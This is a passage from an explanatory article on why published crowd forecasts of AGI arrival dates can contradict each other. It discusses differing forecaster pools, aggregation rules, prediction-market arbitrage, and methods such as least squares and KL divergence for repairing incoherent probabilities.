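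These ranges are worst cases, but they can be wide. On the June 2026 curve for general AI, the 25% and 75% points were about 12 years apart. If an overlap group with that curve made up two thirds of the crowd, the outsiders could in principle move the published date anywhere within those 12 years. If the outsiders held much the same views as the overlap group, they would hardly move it.

When answers are weighted unequally, the limit depends on the overlap group's share of the weight rather than its share of the people. In a Metaculus crowd of 1,800, the newest 57 answers hold half the weight. If those 57 people had skipped the linked question, there would be no limit, even if the other 97% of the crowd had answered both.

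### How unequal the crowds are

In the latest 2026 reading from Metaculus, the follow-up questions about AGI had far fewer forecasters than the two main date questions.

| Question | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| Date of general AI | 1,900 |
| Date of weakly general AI | 1,800 |
| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 357 |
| Human extinction within five years after AGI | 168 |
| First AGI from a for-profit corporation | 129 |
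| First AGI from a government project | 97 |
| Mind uploading within five years after AGI | 85 |
| World economic growth five years after AGI | 35 |
| US employment five years after AGI | 28 |
| Deaths from infectious disease five years after AGI | 14 |

These counts give only the maximum number of forecasters that any two questions could share. The two main date questions could share almost all of their forecasters. People who answered the gap question make up at most about 20% of the forecasters on either date question, so the published dates may not resemble the dates they had in mind.

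At least 32 people answered the corporation question but not the government one, so those who answered both make up at most 75% of the corporation question's forecasters. Even if all forecasters were weighted equally, the corporation median could fall anywhere from about the 33rd to the 67th percentile of the forecasts from people who answered both. The 87% and 11% that Metaculus showed for these questions therefore don't necessarily reflect the same people's views.

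A year earlier, casens's gap question had 332 forecasters and a version about a superintelligent "oracle" had 240, so at least 92 of the first group had not forecast on the oracle version. The main question on weakly general AI already had about 1,700 forecasters.

The format of a question also affects how many people answer. Among Metaculus questions from 2019 and 2020, the median yes-or-no question had 75 forecasters, while the median continuous question, such as one asking for a date or quantity, had 38. Much of this difference may come from the topics, because yes-or-no questions drew only about 1.3 times as many forecasters per user who had marked the question as interesting. The pattern is reversed for AGI, where the two main date questions have more than ten times as many forecasters as the yes-or-no questions about who will build it.

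Linked questions on other subjects have the same problem. *Metaculus and medians*, a blog post about the 2022 monkeypox outbreak, describes one question on infections with 203 forecasters and another on deaths with 77. The crowd forecasts were about 248,000 infections and 541 deaths. Dividing deaths by infections gives a death rate of 0.2%, but at least 126 of the infection forecasters did not forecast deaths.

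### Chance and selection

Even if everyone had the same chance of answering, a small crowd's median would vary with who happened to turn up. Each answer is equally likely to fall before or after the median of the wider population. The share that falls before it has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 1 ÷ (2√n) for n forecasters. To turn this share into years, divide by f, the fraction of answers that fall in each year near the median:

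standard error of the median ≈ 1 ÷ (2f√n)

If 5% of the answers fall in each year near the median, the median's standard error is one year for 100 forecasters, about six months for 357 and about three months for 1,800. The error grows when forecasters disagree more. If only 2% of the answers fell in each year, all three errors would be two and a half times as large. Recency weighting also increases the error, because it then depends on the effective number of forecasters. For a crowd of 1,800, that number is only 164, which raises the error in the 5% case from three months to about nine.

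Chance can therefore explain a contradiction of a year or so between two questions with few forecasters. It is a poor explanation for a ten-year reversal, and a worse one as the crowds grow. The effect of selection doesn't shrink with crowd size. If every cell of the opening table had a thousand times as many people, the crowd would still expect general AI in 2030 and weakly general AI in 2040.

Small crowds are not necessarily bad at forecasting. On 626 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that ran for less than a year, accuracy improved as the crowd grew to about ten people, and only slowly after that. One plausible reason is that the site's most active users, who tend to be good forecasters, answer the questions that few others notice. If so, small and large crowds differ in skill as well as size.

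For AGI, interest in the subject probably matters more. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests that Metaculus' AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI. The review gives no data about them, but the suggestion is reasonable. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to read several paragraphs of criteria about Turing tests and assembling a model car, and even less to forecast the employment rate five years after AGI arrives. The follow-up questions may therefore attract more optimistic forecasters than the main date questions. Checking this would require the individual forecasts.

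80,000 Hours also compares five groups by the year by which each gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving. The years range from 2026 for the leaders of AI companies to 2047 for a group of superforecasters. This 21-year gap can't be attributed to selection alone, because the groups answered at different times between 2022 and 2025 and didn't all use the same definition of AGI.

Even a clear selection effect wouldn't show which crowd to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups forecast the year's progress about equally well, and the later group's slightly better results could have been due to chance. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about AGI, because some think the tests are weak evidence about it. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued that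 AGI is decades away, and Epoch AI partly attributes his disagreement with forecasters who expect it sooner to this doubt about tests.

### Three groups, one question

To measure how much the choice of forecasters matters, an organizer has to ask different groups the same question at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in spring 2026, in the eighth wave of its LEAP panel. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human work, before AI's success rate falls below a given level. For one question, panelists forecast when AI would, by METR's estimate, succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more.

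| Group | Median year for eight-hour tasks | Median forecast of the longest tasks by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The public's date was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. The wording was the same, so the definition of the milestone can't explain the gap. Timing can't explain much of it either, although METR published a result of just over three hours for a new model on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

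Chance also probably doesn't explain the public's late date. If all the panelists had answered, and 5% of each group's answers fell in each year near its median, the standard errors of the medians would be about seven months for the experts and three months for the public. The same calculation gives 15 months for the 60 superforecasters, so the two-year gap between their median and the experts' could easily be due to chance.

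All three groups expected about the same result for the end of 2026, which is surprising given how far apart they were on the later milestone. Pools that agree about the near future can therefore still disagree about later events.

Differences this large could easily reverse the order of two milestones. Suppose a site had asked the public about six-hour tasks and the experts about eight-hour tasks. The public expected three-hour tasks in 2026 and eight-hour tasks in 2037, so it might well have forecast six-hour tasks for around 2033. The site would then have shown the harder tasks arriving about three years before the easier ones.

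The type of expert seems to matter much less. In LEAP's first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers showed a statistically significant difference, hardly more than chance would produce. Economists' forecasts on one question and computer scientists' forecasts on another might therefore be fairly safe to compare, at least if both groups are chosen as carefully as LEAP's.

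The public's date already looks too late. By October 2026, Todd judged a forecast of six hours by the end of the year to be on track (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

### The 2022 tournament

The same institute had earlier run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 making forecasts in teams, explaining them and trying to persuade each other. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their AGI dates are now mainly of historical interest, but they still help separate the effect of who answered from the effect of when they answered.

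One question was when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a system that passes a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it, answers expert questions, solves interview-level programming problems and learns *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Another was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom would be to affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the institute, reports the following medians.

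| | Date of advanced AI | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', although both groups answered a question with the same wording and the same deadline. But only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered. If 2% of the answers fell in each year near the medians, the difference would have a standard error of almost seven years, so chance is a possible explanation but not the most likely one. The figures for AI experts are even less reliable, because they come from nine people on the date question and five on the Bostrom question.

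On the day the tournament forecasts closed, the Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. The Metaculus general AI question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, while the tournament question had no robot test. The Metaculus milestone should have been the harder of the two, yet its date was 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' and six years earlier than the experts'. 80,000 Hours treats the two definitions as the same, which hides this difference in difficulty. If the Metaculus crowd had answered the tournament question, its date would probably have been earlier than 2040.

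Comparing the tournament with a current forecast mixes differences between groups with changes over time. In late 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed April 15, 2030, about 30 years before the superforecasters' 2060. About 20 years of that gap already existed on October 31, 2022, and reflect the different people and criteria. The other ten come from the Metaculus crowd later moving its forecast earlier. These figures don't show how far the tournament's superforecasters would have moved over the same four years.

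#### Superforecasters who follow AI

Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record and a special interest in AI, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 in January 2023. The tournament's superforecasters had given the Bostrom question 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% for the same years. The two groups were close on 2100 but far apart on 2030 and 2050. Forecasters with strong records can therefore disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, and those with a special interest in AI may expect it much earlier.

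The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT came out between the two sets of forecasts and Samotsvety used a different definition. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought the gap was large enough to suggest that the two groups would disagree substantially even on an identical question, though the size of the disagreement would be hard to work out. The commenter guessed that Samotsvety had thought longer about the subject and knew more about the technology.

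#### A lower probability for a later year

The tournament's figures appear to contradict each other. In a survey the institute sent participants after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 13% to AGI by 2070. The tournament's median probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 was about 21%. The survey figure should have been higher, because its deadline was 20 years later and ChatGPT came out during the survey period.

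The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. This is probably harder to achieve than Bostrom's agreement. The pools were also very different. At most 31 of the 78 (40%) had answered the Bostrom question in the tournament, too few for the overlap limit to apply. If those 31 followed AI more closely than the other 47, the survey median could be lower without anyone contradicting themselves. The survey also had no reward for accuracy and no discussion between participants. The medians alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

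#### What happened afterward

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts in the field had underestimated AI. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%.

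So the group with the later AGI date had also expected slower progress in the short run, and progress turned out to be faster than it expected. But the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, weapons and other subjects. Their overall accuracy therefore gave readers no reason to prefer either group.

Todd finds a similar pattern over the 18 months to October 2026: superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. But in the spring 2026 LEAP wave, superforecasters gave earlier median dates than experts for both eight-hour tasks and AGI (2047 against 2050), the opposite of the order in 2022. The pattern therefore doesn't justify correcting a crowd by moving superforecasters' dates a fixed number of years earlier.

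### Traders in separate markets

A prediction market price reflects the views of the people who trade in it, weighted by their money. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) worked out the exact weights in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. They made the standard assumptions that every trader bets to maximize the long-run growth of their wealth (the Kelly criterion), that each trader takes the price as given, and that the market organizer neither gains nor loses money.

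Suppose a share pays one dollar if an event happens and now costs m dollars. A trader with wealth w who gives the event a probability p then buys this many shares:

w × (p − m) ÷ (m × (1 − m))

A negative number means a bet against the event. For every buyer there has to be a seller, so these amounts must add up to zero across all traders. The denominator is the same for everyone, which leaves:

sum of w × (p − m) = 0, and so m = (sum of w × p) ÷ (sum of w)

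The market price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Some traders bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to moving their probability part of the way toward the market's. Each trader's weight is then their wealth multiplied by that fraction, so traders who trust their own judgment more have more influence. *Metaculus and medians* argues that Metaculus lacks this weighting by confidence, because an expert there cannot bet more than someone who is guessing.

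If the same traders bet the same share of the same wealth in every market, the prices would form a linear pool with fixed weights, so probabilities would add up correctly and milestones would stay in the right order. In practice, the traders and the amounts they bet differ between markets. In this example, optimists and skeptics trade on whether two milestones will arrive by the end of 2035.

| | Weakly general AI | Share of the money | General AI | Share of the money |
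|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 95% | 40% | 90% | 75% |
| Skeptics | 10% | 60% | 2% | 25% |
| Price | 44 cents | | 68 cents | |

The harder milestone has the higher price. A trader can profit from this by buying "yes" on weakly general AI for 44 cents and "no" on general AI for 32 cents. The pair costs 76 cents and pays at least a dollar. If general AI arrives in time, weakly general AI has arrived too, and "yes" pays a dollar. If general AI doesn't arrive in time, "no" pays a dollar, and "yes" also pays if the weaker milestone has arrived. Traders who buy this pair push the two prices back toward the right order.

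Traders can only arbitrage between markets, and Metaculus is not a market, so a difference between its general AI question and the copy on Manifold offers no sure profit.

#### Why distant contradictions last

The pair in the example earns at least 24 cents on 76, but the payment may not arrive until the end of 2035. Over nine years, that is a return of only 3.1% a year. Someone who could earn 4% elsewhere would leave the contradiction alone. At 4%, the difference between the two prices has to be more than 4 cents to attract this trader if the markets settle in one year, 18 cents if they settle in five years and 54 cents if they settle in twenty. (A milestone that arrives early would pay sooner, but the trader can't count on that.)

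Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, found evidence of this effect on Polymarket, where people bet real money. One market asked whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. "No" cost about 96 cents for months, presumably not because traders gave the Second Coming a 4% chance, but because a profit of 4% wasn't much for tying up money until the end of the year. They write the price as:

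price = probability × D

D is a discount factor that falls from 1 as the wait gets longer. To estimate it, they looked at contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and didn't later reverse sharply. Nearly certain outcomes had lower prices when settlement was further off, and correcting for the wait removed roughly 48% to 88% of this pattern. They acknowledge that some of the estimated discount may be real doubt about the outcome. Their data also come from contracts that had already settled, none of which lasted as long as a market on AGI in the 2040s would. But if the discount stayed at 4% a year, even a guaranteed $1 payment ten years away would cost only 68 cents.

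Interest on locked-up money makes waiting less costly for traders. Polymarket has introduced rewards of 4% a year for holding some long-dated positions, and its competitor Kalshi pays interest on traders' balances. With 4% interest on the full 76 cents, the pair in the example would be attractive again, though the trader would still have to trust the platform to exist and pay in 2035.

Polymarket also lets traders take money out early when only one outcome of an event can happen. If exactly one of A, B and C will happen, "no" on A and "no" on B together always pay the same as one dollar plus "yes" on C. A trader can exchange the two "no" shares for the dollar and the "yes" share immediately. This makes it cheaper to correct prices that don't add up to 100%, such as those for who will build the first AGI. The exchange works only within one event, so it doesn't help with two milestones in separate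 markets.

Traders correct inconsistent prices when they can get their money back quickly. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that they made about $40 million on Polymarket from such inconsistencies, within single markets and across related ones. Inconsistencies across markets are harder to find, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

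Some basketball bets are linked much like the two milestones, since a team that wins by more than five points has also won. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) covers 173 games over one month. Across 3,042 markets, it found only seven chances during play to make a sure profit within a single market, and half of them were gone within 3.6 seconds. It found 290 such chances between markets on who would win and markets on the winning margin, mostly in the last minutes of games. Too few shares were on offer at the wrong prices for traders to correct the errors fully. These markets settle the same evening, so inconsistencies between linked AGI prices can last much longer.

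A trader also has to be sure that the two questions are linked. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) models a trader who can legally hold both positions, keeps them until the markets settle and can rely on each market to follow its stated rules. With AGI questions, following those rules exactly could produce contradictory results. If a system passed every test for general AI without having learned *Montezuma's Revenge*, the general AI market could settle as "yes" while the weakly general market settled as "no", and the trader who bought the supposedly safe pair would lose all 76 cents.

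## Measuring an inconsistency and computing a consistent forecast

If traders don't correct a contradiction, a site or a reader can still remove it by calculation. The usual method is to find the coherent set of forecasts closest to the published ones. The distance between the two sets measures how badly the published forecasts conflict, and the coherent set can replace them.

### The region of coherent answers

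Suppose a site asks whether weakly general AI will arrive by the start of 2032, and whether general AI will. Each pair of answers is a point in a square, with the probability of weakly general AI on the horizontal axis and the probability of general AI on the vertical axis. Only three outcomes are possible: neither arrives (0, 0), only weakly general AI arrives (1, 0), or both arrive (1, 1). A coherent forecaster divides 100% among these outcomes, so their answers always lie in the triangle with these three points as corners. Answers in the other half of the square give general AI a higher probability than weakly general AI.

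The same construction works for any list of yes-or-no questions. Each possible future is a corner, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't, and the coherent answers fill the space between the corners. With more than two questions, this space is a polytope, a flat-sided solid that can have many dimensions. Hess and Levine explain that each side also corresponds to a bet. If the published answers lie beyond a side, anyone who could trade at those probabilities could make a guaranteed profit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a 2024 study of AI forecasters, accordingly includes an "arbitrage metric" among its measures of inconsistency.

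To measure the distance by least squares, write q for the published probabilities and p for a coherent alternative, and choose p to make this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²

The square root of the smallest sum is the straight-line distance from the published answers to the nearest coherent set of answers. This distance is zero if the published answers are coherent, and if they are not, exactly one coherent set is nearest to them.

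Some forecasts that look contradictory turn out to have a distance of zero. Someone in 2023 could have given equal chances to these three scenarios:

| Weakly general AI | General AI | Superintelligence | Wait from weakly general AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 1 year |
| April 2026 | 2045 | 2046 | About 20 years |
| December 2028 | January 2031 | January 2031 | About 26 months |

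The medians are April 2026, January 2031 and about 26 months, which are the three crowd forecasts from the 2023 post. The forecasts therefore need no correction if they are read as medians.

### Two repairs by least squares

When exactly one of m outcomes must happen, the least-squares repair adds the same amount to every probability:

pᵢ = qᵢ + (1 − total of the q's) ÷ m

The medians for the three possible builders of the first AGI are 10% each, so their total is 70 points short of 100%. The method adds 23.3 points to each, raising it to one third. The distance is 0.40, or 40 percentage points. If the total is too high, the method subtracts instead. When this would make a probability negative, the nearest coherent set has that outcome at 0%, and the rest of the excess is subtracted from the others.

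Suppose a site gives weakly general AI a 45% chance by the start of 2032 and general AI a 54% chance. Mixing medians with averages can produce this kind of reversal. The nearest point in the triangle is on the edge where the two probabilities are equal, so both become 49.5%. Each answer moves by 4.5 points, and the distance is 6.4 points.

Equal movement makes sense if both published figures are equally reliable. If one question has more forecasters, the site can multiply each squared change by the number of people who answered. The repaired probability is then a weighted average:

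p = (n₁ × 45% + n₂ × 54%) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

| Forecasters on weakly general AI | Forecasters on general AI | Repaired probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 47.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5% |
| 100 | 300 | 51.8% |
| 100 | 1,900 | 53.6% |

On a site that gives recent forecasts more weight, the effective number of forecasters would be a better weight than the count. With 357 people forecasting weakly general AI and 1,800 forecasting general AI, weighting by count gives 52.5%. The effective numbers under Metaculus' formula are 70 and 164, and weighting by those gives 51.3%.

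A repaired forecast gets a better (lower) total Brier score than the original, whatever happens. In the 45% and 54% example, the total falls from 0.494 to 0.490 if neither milestone arrives, from 0.514 to 0.510 if both arrive, and from 0.594 to 0.500 if only weakly general AI arrives. One of the two individual scores can still get worse. If neither milestone arrives, raising weakly general AI from 45% to 49.5% worsens its score, but lowering general AI from 54% to 49.5% improves its score by more.

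### Relative entropy

Least squares treats a change from 50% to 60% the same as one from 0.1% to 10.1%. For many purposes the second change is much larger, because it turns a remote possibility into a serious one. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, takes this into account. For one yes-or-no question, the version that Hess and Levine use is:

p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

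This is the average extra surprise for someone who forecasts q when the true probability is p. By this measure, the change from 0.1% to 10.1% is about 18 times as large as the change from 50% to 60%. Swapping p and q in the formula gives the transposed divergence.

For the 45% and 54% forecasts, all three methods give 49.5% because both figures are near the middle of the scale. If the forecasts were 1% for weakly general AI and 10% for general AI, least squares would make both 5.5%, while KL divergence would make both 3.2%. The methods also differ when one forecast is close to certainty. In an example from Hess and Levine, shown here with the least-squares result added, exactly one of three events must happen, but the given probabilities total 169%.

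| | Given | Least squares | KL divergence | Transposed KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 10% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Event 2 | 60% | 30.5% | 11% | 30% |
| Event 3 | 99% | 69.5% | 89% | 66% |

Minimizing KL divergence divides all three odds by the same number, here about 13. Odds of 99 to 1 still give a high probability after this division, so the most confident answer dominates the result.

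Hess and Levine recommend KL divergence for a forecaster who wants to correct their own answers before a logarithmic rule scores them, because the correction then improves the total score in every outcome. They recommend the transposed version for merging independent sources. If each source has watched a number of trials and reports how often its event occurred, minimizing the transposed divergence, weighted by each source's number of trials, gives the coherent probabilities that make those reports most likely. Crowd forecasts of AGI don't come from repeated trials, so this argument supports using the method on them only by analogy.

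The choice of distance also affects whether a site should repair forecasts before or after averaging them. In Pettigrew's flu example, least squares changes Amira's 50% and 10% to 70% and 30%, and Benito's 20% and 60% to 30% and 70%. With the same weights as before, 0.4 and 0.6, the repaired forecasts average to a 46% chance of a pandemic, and averaging first also gives 46%. If the site rescales the probabilities instead, which minimizes another version of relative entropy, it gets 48% by repairing first and 44% by averaging first.

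This agreement doesn't extend to the order of milestones. Suppose Ada gives weakly general AI 30% and general AI 50%, and Ben gives them 50% and 30%. The averages are 40% and 40%, which need no repair because Ben's answers offset Ada's mistake. Repairing Ada's forecasts first would change both of hers to 40%, and the averages would then be 45% and 35%.

### Panels whose members skip questions

In 2006, Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed using the nearest coherent forecast to combine a whole panel's answers. Under their coherent approximation principle, an organizer takes all the members' forecasts and finds the coherent probabilities that minimize the total squared change. Members can contradict themselves or skip questions. If everyone is coherent and answers every question, the result is the ordinary average.

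The method in effect treats the answers as coherent probabilities plus random noise. If the noise has the same spread on every answer, the result is the most likely set of underlying probabilities.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues use a small example in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* to show why averaging isn't enough when people skip questions.

| | Event A | Event B | Both |
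|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 75% | 20% | – |
| Bob | 60% | – | 40% |
| Chris | – | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 67.5% | 10% | 20% |

Each person's forecasts are coherent, but the averages are not, because the average probability that both A and B happen is twice the average probability of B. The coherent approximation principle leaves the probability of A at 67.5% and changes the probabilities of B and of A and B together to 15% each.

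The exact calculation becomes impractical for large panels, because the number of possible futures doubles with each additional basic event. Osherson and Vardi's own approximate method took hours on a panel of realistic size. Predd and colleagues made the problem manageable by enforcing coherence on a few questions at a time:

1. Collect each forecast as an event and a probability. If several people forecast the same event, average their answers and record how many there were.
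2. Divide the events into small, overlapping groups with a direct logical link, such as "A", "B" and "A and B".
3. Replace the probabilities in one group with the nearest coherent ones, weighted by the number of answers, and leave all the others unchanged.
4. Do the same for each remaining group, using the updated probabilities.
5. Go through all the groups again until the numbers stop changing, because repairing one group can upset another.

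The output is one probability for each event. The probabilities within each group are coherent in the limit, but the full set may not be if the groups leave out some links. Larger groups capture more links but take longer to process.

The procedure can also end at a coherent set that isn't the nearest one. Suppose a site's forecasts are 30% for weakly general AI by 2030, 40% for general AI by 2030 and 32% for general AI by 2032. Repairing the two forecasts for 2030 makes both 35%. Repairing the two for general AI then makes both 33.5%. Every rule now holds, so the procedure stops at 35%, 33.5% and 33.5%. The nearest coherent set is 34% for all three. The difference is small in this example, and a modified procedure called Dykstra's algorithm finds the exact answer.

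Predd and colleagues tested their algorithm on five sets of forecasts by 160 people in total. Business students forecast stock prices, other students forecast economic indicators, basketball fans forecast events in two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners answered questions about property and pollution. Each person judged 10 simple events and 24 compound ones, such as "A and B" or "A or not B". The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

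| | Stocks | Economy | Game 1 | Game 2 | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
| Each person repaired separately | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.257 |
| Plain average | 0.286 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| Algorithm's combined forecast | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.220 |

The combined forecast's Brier score was 3% to 14% better than the plain average's. The theory guarantees some improvement, so only the size of the gain is an experimental finding. Another measure was the average probability given to true events minus the average given to false ones. On that measure, combining the panel did worse than repairing each person's forecasts separately in four of the five sets. The algorithm took about ten seconds on the largest set.

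Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. On stocks, the students' original answers scored much worse than that, and the combined forecast scored only slightly better than 0.25. Most of the improvement came from removing error caused by incoherent answers, not from finding useful knowledge about stocks.

### Counting implied answers

With this method, a person who answers more questions has more influence. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (Pettigrew, 2017) shows that this happens even if the extra answers add no new information. For example, Amira gives three exclusive outcomes 30%, 60% and 10%. Benito gives the first two 20% and 60% and skips the third, although his answers imply 20% for it. If he states that 20%, the combined forecast is 25%, 60% and 15%. If he leaves it out, the combined forecast is 26.3%, 61.3% and 12.5%, which is closer to Amira's. Dividing the total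 change to each person's forecasts by the number of questions they answered reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Hess and Levine's method for merging experts avoids this dependence. It computes every probability that an expert's answers imply, averages the divergence over a set of these for each expert, and adds up these averages. In one of their examples, exactly one of four outcomes must happen. The second expert gives "outcome 2 or 3" a 20% chance. The first expert never mentions that event, but their answers imply 40% for outcome 3 alone. Merging only the stated answers gives "outcome 2 or 3" a probability of 22% to 25%, depending on the divergence. Including the implied answers raises it to between 41% and 47%.

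They also tried merging two simple methods of guessing a missing letter in a five-letter word, one based on the two letters before the gap and the other on the two letters after it. With KL divergence, the merged forecast gave the correct letter the highest probability about 34% of the time, compared with 33% for the transposed version. The difference is too small to settle which version to use for this task, let alone for AGI forecasts.

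### More weight for coherent forecasters

How far a person's forecasts are from coherence may also indicate how good those forecasts are. *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty*, from 2009, argued for giving more coherent people more weight. A later study, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, weighted people by their likely credibility. This was significantly more accurate than the unweighted algorithm on nearly half a million forecasts about the 2008 US presidential election, made by about 16,000 people.

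Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, compared several formulas. The one they preferred is:

weight = e^(−β × distance)

The organizer chooses β. At β = 0, all forecasters have equal weight, and higher values penalize incoherence more. A forecaster who gives general AI a probability nine percentage points higher than they give weakly general AI has a distance of 0.064. They have 53% of a coherent forecaster's weight at β = 10 and 0.2% at β = 100.

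Collins and colleagues first repaired everyone's answers, so any further gain came from the weights alone. They used data from two kinds of task:

- In a general-knowledge task, 58 students judged linked statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin or either of them was the first person on the moon. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights.
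- In a statistical task, 2,858 people estimated probabilities that they could have calculated from the information given. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%.

These are the best results from many combinations of formula, β and group size. In the general-knowledge task, weighting helped more when the linked statements were far apart in the questionnaire. People who knew the answer were coherent either way, but those who were guessing found it harder to match their earlier answers when the statements were far apart than when they came one after another.

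Coherence can also be a poor guide to knowledge. In the statistical task, four people answered 50% to every question, which happened to be coherent. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, so with β = 100, accuracy fell as groups grew. In the general-knowledge task, coherence on other topics was only a weak guide to accuracy, so a site can't measure coherence on one topic and rely on it for all the others.

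Linked AGI questions are often on separate pages, which resembles the condition in which weighting forecasters by coherence worked best. But nobody knows the date of AGI the way some people know who first walked on the moon, so coherence is less likely to identify experts. Weighting by coherence would also give full weight to someone who answers only one of the linked questions, and so can't contradict themselves, but less weight to someone who answers all of them and forgets to update one.

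### Where the repair goes wrong

You can't tell from the distance why forecasts conflict. A site could show 45% and 54% because it averages the forecasts on one question and takes the median on the other, because different people answered, or because many forecasters really think general AI is more likely to arrive by 2032. In each case, the distance is 6.4 points and the repair changes both forecasts to 49.5%.

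A coherent repaired forecast can still misrepresent the crowd. In the earlier example of five coherent forecasters, the site showed a median of 48% for weakly general AI and an average of 54.2% for general AI. Least squares changes both to about 51%, which implies no chance that weakly general AI arrives by 2032 without general AI, although four of the five forecasters gave that some probability. Least squares always makes an inconsistent pair equal, because the nearest coherent point lies on the boundary of the coherent region, where the two probabilities are the same. Using one aggregation rule for both questions would have given 48% and 45% with medians, or 56.4% and 54.2% with averages.

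The most serious problem arises when the two questions have different forecaster pools, because the repair treats the difference between the pools as random error. Suppose the optimists and skeptics from the trading example are forecasters and have the same beliefs as before. Optimists give weakly general AI a probability of 95% and general AI 90%, while skeptics give them 10% and 2%. All 100 people, 40 optimists and 60 skeptics, answer the first question, but only 30 optimists and 10 skeptics answer the second.

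| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published averages | 44% | 68% |
| Least squares, weighted by number of forecasters | 51% | 51% |
| Averages if all 100 had answered both | 44% | 37% |

The repair makes the figure for weakly general AI, which had represented all 100 people, inaccurate and leaves the figure for general AI 14 points too high. If the site's operators knew which crowd was more representative, they could hold that crowd's figure fixed. *Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* describes an algorithm that allows this. Here, holding the figure for weakly general AI fixed would make both figures 44%, which is right for weakly general AI but still seven points too high for general AI.

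If the site has individual answers, it can compute a better forecast by filling in the questions each person skipped. Pettigrew suggests considering every coherent way to complete a person's forecasts and, in simple cases, using the midpoint. An optimist who gave weakly general AI 95% and skipped general AI could coherently have given it anything from 0% to 95%, so the midpoint is 47.5%. For a skeptic, the midpoint is 5%. Averaging the completed forecasts gives 44% for weakly general AI and 34% for general AI, close to the 37% that the full crowd would have given for general AI. The midpoint is much too low for an optimist who would have said 90%, but this has little effect on the average because only ten optimists skipped the question. If most of them had skipped it, the average would have been much too low.

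## How to tell an artifact from a crowd that contradicts itself

Filling in skipped answers helps only if skipped questions caused the contradiction. Other causes need other corrections, so the cause has to be found first. Each row of this table shows the effect one cause can have on its own. The row for the median rule, for example, assumes that the same people answered every question, that each person's forecasts were coherent, and that their weights stayed the same throughout.

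| Cause | Order | Total | Gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rule | No | Yes, with three or more outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recency weighting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different forecaster pools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual inconsistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear pool | No | No | Yes for median dates, no for mean dates | Yes |

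The "no" entries in the table are the useful ones because they rule out a cause. A mismatched product is almost no help in identifying the cause, because every cause in the table can produce one.

### A test with individual forecasts

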